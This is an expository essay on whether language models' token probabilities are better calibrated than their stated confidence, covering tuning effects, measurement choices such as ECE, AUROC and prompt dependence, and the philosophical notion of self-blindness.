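# Calibrated Probabilities, Miscalibrated Reports: Are Language Models Partly Self-Blind About Their Degrees of Belief?

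## Two ways a language model shows how sure it is

A large language model, the kind of program that generates text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shows how confident it is in an answer in two ways. First, before it writes anything, it internally assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, and so to the possible answers. Second, if someone asks how sure it is, it writes a reply such as "about 90%" or "fairly confident". The two often disagree. In many experiments, the probabilities match the model's success rate more closely than the written statements do, although the result depends on the model and on how researchers take the measurements.

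Engineers care about the mismatch because they want to know which signal to trust. It also bears on the older philosophical question of whether a rational being could have beliefs but lack the ordinary first-person way of knowing about them.

### From a question to a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe how a model gets from question to answer. The network first turns each input token into a long list of numbers, and tokens with similar uses get similar lists. A stack of processing blocks, called the transformer, then revises these lists block by block so that each reflects how its token relates to the others in the text. A final layer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in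 the vocabulary, and a last calculation converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

In their example, the question is "Who directed Fight Club?" The distribution over the next token might put most of its weight on "David", a little on "Quentin" and almost nothing on the rest. The program then samples, which means that it picks one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and the next pick may well be "Fincher". Because only the chosen tokens are added, a user reads "David Fincher" whether the model gave that name 95% or 40%, and the text that later steps take as input doesn't include the probability.

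A setting called temperature adjusts the lottery. The program divides every logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose these are 90% and 10% for two candidate tokens. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 75% and 25%, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 99% and 1%. Near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable token. The order of the candidates never changes, but the same network can look more or less certain depending on a setting that the user may not know about.

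### Base models and tuned models

The logits depend on training, which has two broad phases. A well-documented recent example is the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. They first trained a base model, which learns only to predict text, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, plus two much shorter rounds on selected material. At each position in the text, training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

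Training with that penalty pushes a base model to give its answers accurate probabilities. Suppose the model puts 70% on its top answer across a batch of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that long training should make most corrections of this kind, at least where the network can learn them easily. They prove one step of the argument and partly support the others, and their experiments on base models are consistent with it.

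Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards that one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, training the base model took about 47 days and the tuning about nine. Olmo 3 Think is called a reasoning model because it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer.

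Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a model tuned on people's preferences, and this tuning changes what the model's probabilities are trained to do. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, explain the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which a model of people's judgments supplies the reward. The training rewards the response people like best, not probabilities that match how often each response is right. If raters always prefer answer A to answer B, the model is rewarded for putting nearly all the probability on A, even where A is correct only 70% of the time. There is thus reason to expect base models to have good probabilities and tuning to make them worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, find that tuned models answer more accurately,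 but their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

### Four measures on one question

Researchers have several ways to measure a model's confidence, and the table applies four of them to the Fight Club question. All four values are hypothetical. The last three are Keeling and Street's illustrations, and the first is an invented figure to go with them.

| Measure | Procedure | Reading for "Fincher" |
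|---|---|---|
| Token probability | List directors under the letters A, B and C, and read the probability of Fincher's letter | 90% |
| Probability of "True" | Show the model the claim that Fincher directed the film, ask "True or False?", and read the probability of "True" | 75% |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the question 100 times and count the answers that name Fincher | 95 of 100 |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask how confident the model is and read what it writes | "75%" |

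Token probability is simplest to use when one token carries the whole answer, which is why so much of the research uses multiple choice. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that set the pattern for much of this field, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) printed lettered options under each question and read the probabilities of the letters. They stressed that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise the probability of a correct answer is split between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way to phrase it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, made the more general point that the probability of a string reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the claim. The probability of a longer answer is also the product of its tokens' probabilities,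 so ten tokens at 90% each come to only 35%. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which in this case is 90%.

The measured probability also depends on when it is read and on the wording of the prompt. For reasoning models, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, read the probability of the final letter after the model has written out its reasoning. This measures the model's confidence given that reasoning, which may be much higher than its confidence at the start. The prompt matters because an answer's token probability always depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and read their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers,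 which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

The probability of "True" avoids the problem of wording. Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then showed it the question and the proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of "(A)". This is still a token probability, but the token now represents a judgment about a whole claim. Kadavath and colleagues were careful about calling this introspection, because whether George Washington was the first president is a fact about the world even when the model proposed the name, and the model in their setup had no way to tell text it had written from text someone else supplied.

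Measuring agreement among samples takes the most computation and the least access to the model's internals. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each to a short form (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same), and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 40 of 100 answers name Fincher, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, the confidence in Fincher is 40%. This share estimates the total probability of every string that means "Fincher". It is therefore not really an alternative to token probability, since the two would match for a one-token answer under the same prompt, given enough samples. Tian and colleagues relied on this when they used ten samples per question to estimate token probabilities for commercial models whose probabilities were not available.

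To measure verbalized confidence, researchers read the model's words rather than the distribution behind them. The method goes back to Lin and colleagues, who called it "verbalized probability" and trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a number such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". Tian and colleagues tried the main variations on later chatbots, asking for answer and confidence together or in two rounds, for one guess or several guesses with a probability each, and for numbers or phrases such as "almost certain". They scored the phrases using a survey in which 123 people had said what probability they associated with each phrase. When a model writes "75%", it samples those tokens from a distribution that may also give some weight to "90%", so a second request can produce a different figure. The token probabilities of a confidence statement are therefore distinct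 from the token probability of the answer it describes.

People outside the company that runs a model can often see only its text, not its token probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists these probabilities as an optional output, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every option. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that the probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Studies that need exact token probabilities therefore mostly use open models, which tend to be smaller than the leading commercial ones. Kim and Kang's largest model, for example, had 72 billion parameters. Results from these studies may not hold for the strongest systems.

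### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two respects. The first is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model holds with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

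The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps, so ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable.

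The second respect is ranking, which researchers measure with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. A model answers ten questions and gets five right. Two signals, X and Y, each give five of the answers a probability of 40% and the other five 60%. One bin holds the answers below 50%, and the other holds those at 50% or above.

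| | Right among the five at 40% | Right among the five at 60% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal X | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Signal Y | 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Signal X has no calibration error, since two of its five answers at 40% and three of its five at 60% are right. But it ranks answers badly. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and the two tie in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Signal Y gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its confidence is off by 40 points in both bins, because all its answers at 60% are right and all its answers at 40% are wrong.

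Signal Y is easy to repair, because a reader who knows its pattern can treat 60% as "right" and 40% as "wrong". Relabelling can't repair signal X, because its 60% covers three right answers and two wrong ones, with nothing to separate them. A signal that is far too confident can be as easy to repair as signal Y. If a model wrote "95%" after every right answer and "90%" after every wrong one, its ECE would be 0.425 over these ten questions, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1. A model that wrote "50%" every time would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

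Some papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Both faults raise the score, so lower is better. Signal Y scores 0.16 and signal X scores 0.24, which is barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering "50%" every time.

The difference between the two faults matters for any claim about self-knowledge. Stated confidence with a high ECE doesn't match the model's actual accuracy, but if its AUROC is also high, it still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the AUROC is near 0.5, stated confidence gives almost no information about which answers are right, even if its ECE is low.

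### Credence, self-blindness and the question

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Someone who is 80% sure that Fincher directed Fight Club has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. Philosophers normally take credences to be real mental states that, as Keeling and Street put it, combine with a person's utilities (how much they value each outcome) to explain behaviour.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called a creature self-blind if it is normally rational and has mental states and the concepts of them, but can learn about its own states only from outside evidence, as another person would. He compared it to a colour-blind person who learns about colours from a book (Parrott, 2017, *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*), and argued that a self-blind creature is impossible.

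A language model with accurate token probabilities but inaccurate statements of confidence looks like a candidate for partial self-blindness. Its probabilities behave in some ways like credences, and its written "90%" has the form of a first-person report but doesn't match them. But this would be self-blindness only if the probabilities, or something close to them, really are the model's degrees of belief, and the written number is a report on them and not merely a poor forecast of whether the answer is right.

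## How large the gap is, and what preference tuning does to it

The case for partial self-blindness starts from the finding that, for some models on some tasks, token probabilities match how often the model is right but its stated confidence doesn't. On other tasks, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. The tuning that turns a base model into an assistant can worsen the calibration of either. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, also depends on how researchers measure it.

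### Why text prediction favours calibrated probabilities

The reason to expect good token probabilities is the logarithmic penalty used to train base models. A case with two possible answers shows how it works. Suppose that, across many contexts the network can't tell apart, the next token is A in a fraction $q$ of cases and B in the rest, and that the network gives A the probability $p$. The penalty is $-\log p$ whenever A comes next and $-\log(1-p)$ whenever B does, so the average penalty is

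$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its slope is

$$L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative while $p$ is below $q$ and positive once $p$ is above it, so the average penalty is lowest at exactly $p = q$. If A comes next 70% of the time, a network that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.611. The average penalty is 0.693 if the network gives A 50%, 0.765 if it gives 90%, and 1.389 if it gives 99%. Overconfidence in A raises the average because the penalty is then very large each time B comes next.

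Many other scoring rules don't have this property. Suppose training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that answers A with probability $p$, and B otherwise, earns $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$ points on average. This increases with $p$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, which earns 0.70 points per question, compared with 0.58 for answering A 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes models towards putting all their probability on one answer in this way, although developers usually limit this by also penalising the model for moving far from where it started.

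The argument for calibration doesn't guarantee that the probabilities match the truth, because $q$ in the derivation is a frequency in text, and text is sometimes wrong. If most passages that raise a question repeat a popular misconception, the network minimizes its penalty by giving the misconception a high probability. The argument also covers only the kind of text in the training data. Exam questions with lettered options are a fairly special kind of text, so only experiments can show whether good probabilities carry over to them.

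### Base models on multiple-choice questions

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got a much better result with larger models and a more favourable format. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions, including BIG Bench, a large set of tasks from many contributors, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of a few solved examples to the prompt. It was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

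The base models' good calibration depended heavily on the format of the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The largest model's probability of "True" was quite well calibrated on answers that people had written, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. But when the model judged its own answers with no solved examples in the prompt, the probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved it a lot.

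### What tuning does to token probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after the company tuned the model. Each chart groups the answer options A to D by the probability the model gave them and plots how often the options in each group were right. The probabilities generally matched the success rates before tuning, but matched them much less well afterward. The base and tuned models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so the loss of calibration did not come with more accurate answers. The charts cover only token probabilities, so they don't show whether tuning changed the gap between these and GPT-4's stated confidence.

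Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage in models that Anthropic had tuned to be helpful and harmless, and found much of it easy to undo. Raising the temperature to 2.5 made the tuned models fairly well calibrated on three different sets of questions. This suggests that tuning had mostly sharpened the distribution, as a low temperature does. With two possible answers, sharpening by that factor turns a probability of 70% into 89%, and a temperature of 2.5 turns it back. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

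Later results on temperature scaling are mixed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) shows that it is one of three repairs that improve a model's calibration curves after direct preference optimization. Tian and colleagues had less success with the chatbots of 2023. For GPT-3.5, fitting a temperature reduced the ECE of the token-based measure only from 0.256 to 0.180 on science questions, and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA. This may be partly because they estimated each probability from ten samples. When all ten agree, the estimate is 100%, which no temperature can lower.

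The damage also varies from model to model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, may harm calibration more than preference tuning does. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages of training separately and found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, applied afterwards, made little further difference, even over several passes through the data. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual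 wordings of a question, while the answers of the tuned chat version varied more with the wording. This comparison covers all of the tuning together, so it doesn't show which step was responsible.

### Two studies of stated confidence in chatbots

If tuning damages token probabilities, stated confidence might be the better signal in a tuned model, and Tian and colleagues found that it often was. They asked five chatbots factual questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE of two signals. "Sampled" estimates the token probability as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. "Stated" is the number the model wrote when asked for its best guess and the probability that it was correct.

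| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

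Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The advantage grew when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. On SciQ, that prompt cut GPT-4's error from 0.201 to 0.056 and Claude 2's from 0.204 to 0.048. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering didn't help.

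Ranking is a different matter. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 scored 0.865 with sampled confidence and 0.793 with stated confidence, and Claude 1 scored 0.915 and 0.839. The sampled measure was also ahead for both models on SciQ. For these two models, then, stated confidence was often closer to the right level but worse at picking out the wrong answers. (For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two signals were about equal on TriviaQA and SciQ.)

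Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found much worse results for stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They used a plain prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence level on eight sets of questions, covering arithmetic, common sense, law, ethics and other subjects. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Averaged over the eight sets, the ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. The average AUROC was 0.513, 0.551 and 0.627 respectively, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was only a weak guide to which of its answers were wrong.

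In one of their experiments, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues mostly measured stated confidence on its own, and a high error there doesn't show that the token probabilities were any better. Where they did compare signals on GPT-3.5, their result on calibration was close to that of Tian and colleagues. Over five sets of questions, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.178 when the prompt asked for several guesses, and agreement among five sampled answers had an ECE of 0.187. On ranking, the samples were ahead, with an average AUROC of 0.730 against 0.652. (The samples included step-by-step reasoning and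 the guesses did not, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence directly with token probabilities only for GPT-3. Token probabilities did slightly better overall, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 for stated confidence, but the difference varied with the task. On arithmetic, under a prompt that asked for several guesses, the probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.356, against 0.774 for stated confidence. On business ethics, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.182 against 0.277.

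The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and said their results might not hold for reasoning. Xiong and colleagues included questions on reasoning and professional knowledge, which the models often got wrong. A model that writes "90%" whatever the question will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly calibrated on hard ones.

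### What tuning does to stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the stated confidence of two open models before and after preference tuning. A version of Llama 3 8B was tuned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Tulu 2 7B was tuned with direct preference optimization. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before tuning and were mostly near the top afterwards.

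Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. Accuracy generally rose, but the ECE of stated confidence also rose, and stated confidence became less reliable at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The models' statements had become less informative, which an upward shift in confidence alone wouldn't explain.

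Their proposed cause is the reward model, the network that stands in for human judgments and scores each response during training. To test this, they took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people had preferred and one that they had rejected, and added a stated confidence to each, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In the most informative version, both responses had the same text and only the number differed. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, even when the text was the rejected response. When the preferred response had the low number and the rejected response had the high one, the reward models scored the rejected response higher much more often than they had without the numbers.

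This shows that the reward models had the bias, but the link to the tuned model's behaviour is less direct. In the ordinary PPO runs, the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few if any such scores to reward. The bias may have acted more generally, for example by rewarding assured wording, and the effect may then have carried over to the numbers. Leng and colleagues also found that correcting the reward model's bias before training produced better-calibrated statements, which supports the link. Xiong and colleagues suggest that overconfidence could also arise before any preference tuning, because people tend to use high, round numbers when they state their confidence in writing, and a model trained on their text may imitate them.

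None of these results shows that tuning widens the gap between token probabilities and stated confidence, though this is a common claim. A proper test would measure both signals on the same questions before and after tuning. OpenAI's charts and one by Tian and colleagues compare only token probabilities before and after. In Tian and colleagues' chart, reinforcement learning generally worsens the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. Leng and colleagues compare only stated confidence before and after. Tuning can make both signals less calibrated, and if the token probabilities lose more calibration than the stated confidence does, the gap shrinks or even reverses. The high token-based errors for chatbots in the table above fit this possibility.

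The test is also hard to run, because many base models don't reliably state a confidence when asked. Kim and Kang tried it with the base versions of their five models. They could use 93% and 97% of the responses from the two Qwen models, but only 37% from Mistral 7B, 16% from Llama 3 8B and 12% from Ministral 3 8B. For the last three, there was little stated confidence from before tuning to compare with. Tuning makes stated confidence widely available, so it is somewhat misleading to say that tuning widens an existing gap.

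### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies of small open models find large gaps in the direction that the self-blindness comparison requires. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They read the probability of the answer letter, then asked in a follow-up message for a confidence between 0 and 1. They tried several wordings of the prompt, and the table averages over those that produced enough readable confidence statements.

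| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.540 | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.582 | 27.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.416 | 29.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.358 | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.286 | 15.7% |

All five models did poorly on the questions and still stated high confidence, on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The direction of the result was the same when the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

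The calibration of token probabilities varies much more across the five models than the calibration of stated confidence. The ECE ranges from 0.085 to 0.497 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence. Only Llama and Mistral come close to combining well-calibrated token probabilities with poorly calibrated stated confidence. Gemma's token probabilities are also far too high, and its stated confidence is even higher.

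The gap also depended on question difficulty. On four easier sets of questions, it was typically near zero or negative, with individual results between about −0.32 and +0.30. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the worst failures where a model stated high confidence even though its accuracy was low and its probability was spread over many options. These cases matter most for the self-blindness comparison because the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its distribution.

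Karmakar and Chatterjee's figures cover calibration but not ranking. Ferdous (2026) measured both, using AUROC for ranking, in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Two models of about 2 billion parameters each had to pick the right name for a dish in a photograph from four options. Ferdous used 100 photographs, both clean and with blur, compression, poor lighting and similar faults at three levels of severity, for a total of 3,800 predictions.

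One model, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. On clean images, the AUROC was 0.49 for its stated confidence and 0.92 for its average token probability. This comparison is weak because the model was right on 99% of the clean images, leaving about one wrong answer. Some of the degraded conditions are more informative. With heavy loss of resolution, where about eight answers were wrong, the AUROC was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for token probability. With heavy motion blur, where about seven were wrong, it was 0.57 and 0.96. These are still few errors, but the 95% intervals for the two signals don't overlap in either condition.

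The title's claim that these models "know when they are wrong" fails in the hardest condition. In very dark images, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly worse than guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by only 0.06, and the token probability's AUROC was 0.62, with an interval that included chance. The second model, SmolVLM, failed in the same condition. It stated a numerical confidence in only one of five trial attempts, so Ferdous could measure only its token probabilities, which ranked answers better than chance in most conditions but less well than Qwen2-VL's. Ferdous notes that Qwen2-VL's near-constant stated confidence of 0.90 may come partly from the study's use of a single prompt.

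### How the comparison itself can change the result

Because an answer's token probability depends on the prompt, a study has to choose which prompt to use. Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers measures how much this choice matters. Their five tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answered four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. The stated confidence and the judgment of correctness stayed fixed as well, so only the token probability could change. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

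| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token probability measured after the bare question, but a lower AUROC than the token probability measured after the original prompt. A researcher could therefore report either signal as better without making an arithmetic error. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only reversals where the statistical intervals supported both results.

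The two ECE averages for token probability are almost equal because large changes in the individual combinations went in both directions and cancelled out. The gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.287 on average when the prompt changed, nearly as much as the average size of the gap after the bare question (0.304). The token probability was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how often the model is right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

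The most important part of the prompt was the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the AUROC of the token probability from 0.549 to 0.722, and asking for a probability as well hardly changed it further. This is probably because, without the instruction, a chatbot gives much of its probability to full sentences, so the probability of a two-word answer mostly reflects style. There is also a selection effect. Because the models always chose the most probable next token, the answer that a prompt produced tends to have a high probability after that prompt. Its token probability was on average 0.187 higher than that of an answer the same model gave under another prompt.

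Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline and that the choice of prompt should depend on the purpose. For a question about self-knowledge, the original prompt seems the natural choice, because a report on a state of mind should match the state at the time of the report. With that prompt, the token probabilities did better than the statements on both measures, though only modestly in ranking. But they were overconfident everywhere, so they were not well calibrated either.

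The choice of prompt matters less for multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter, changing the prompt moved the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models and never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. The gap for the fifth model, Qwen3.5 9B, moved by 0.343 on one set of questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee's MMLU-Pro results are therefore probably less affected by the choice of prompt than comparisons based on free-form answers, though their questions were much harder than Kim and Kang's.

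A similar problem arises in multiple choice, because a model may give some of its probability to tokens that aren't option letters. Suppose it gives B 9%, the other letters 1% in total, and the remaining 90% to sentence openers such as "The". A researcher can report a confidence of 9% in B, or divide by the letters' 10% total and report 90%. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the ECE both ways and found an average difference of 0.149. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B, whose ECE was 0.891 by the first definition and 0.066 by the second. Their main results use the second.

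Grading errors can also distort the results. In one test, the prompt asked the models to reason before answering, but the scoring program read only the first character of each response. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.796 to 0.142, and most of the drop disappeared once the program looked for the final answer. A mistake like that would make any confident model look badly overconfident by either signal.

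Stated confidence can depend on an answer's wording at least as much as on its truth. Kim and Kang replaced the model's own answer with various others and asked for the probability that each was correct. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. In 46% of these pairs the right and wrong answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong one got more.

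### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the direct comparisons come from small open models. Karmakar and Chatterjee's main comparison goes up to about 8 billion parameters, and Ferdous's two models have about 2 billion each. Kim and Kang repeated their main test on four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that changing the prompt mattered at least as much in those models. The figures for leading commercial models are from 2023. In several of the early studies, both stated confidence and token probabilities improved with more capable models. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, for example, the calibration error of GPT-4's stated confidence was about a third of GPT-3's. The 2023 figures are therefore likely a poor guide to the best current models.

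The companies that build those models could measure their calibration, since they can read the token probabilities that many of them don't offer to users. But they publish little about it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The reports had results for dozens of ability and safety tests, but none had a calibration figure. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 were the exception, and the later reports in the review didn't include similar ones.

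## A badly calibrated report is not the same as a false self-report

Calibration is the match between reported confidence and the world, whereas self-blindness concerns how the report relates to the speaker's own credence. A report is faithful if it matches that credence, even if the credence is far off. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same distinction for language models. Avoiding all error would require a model's output to match the external world, but faithfulness requires it only to match the model's internal state. If a model is confident, sounds confident and is wrong, they call the error an "honest mistake".

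The tests in this section use token probabilities, or agreement among sampled answers, as a stand-in for a language model's credences. Whether a model has credences at all is a separate dispute.

### Four cases, and a fifth

Suppose a speaker has 60% credence in each of many answers. The speaker reports either 60% or 95% for all of them, and either 60% or 40% of the answers are right.

| Report | Answers right | Report minus success rate | Report minus credence | Verdict |
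|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points | Calibrated and faithful |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points | Miscalibrated but faithful |
| 95% | 60% | 35 points | 35 points | Miscalibrated and unfaithful, from a good credence |
| 95% | 40% | 55 points | 35 points | Miscalibrated and unfaithful, from a bad credence |

A speaker who reports 60% confidence, has a credence of 60%, and is right 40% of the time is overconfident but reports its confidence accurately. Learning more about the subject would help this speaker more than self-knowledge, which wouldn't correct the error. Only the two cases with a report of 95% bear on self-blindness. In the last one, the report exceeds the success rate by 55 points, of which 20 arise because the credence is too high and 35 because the report overstates the credence.

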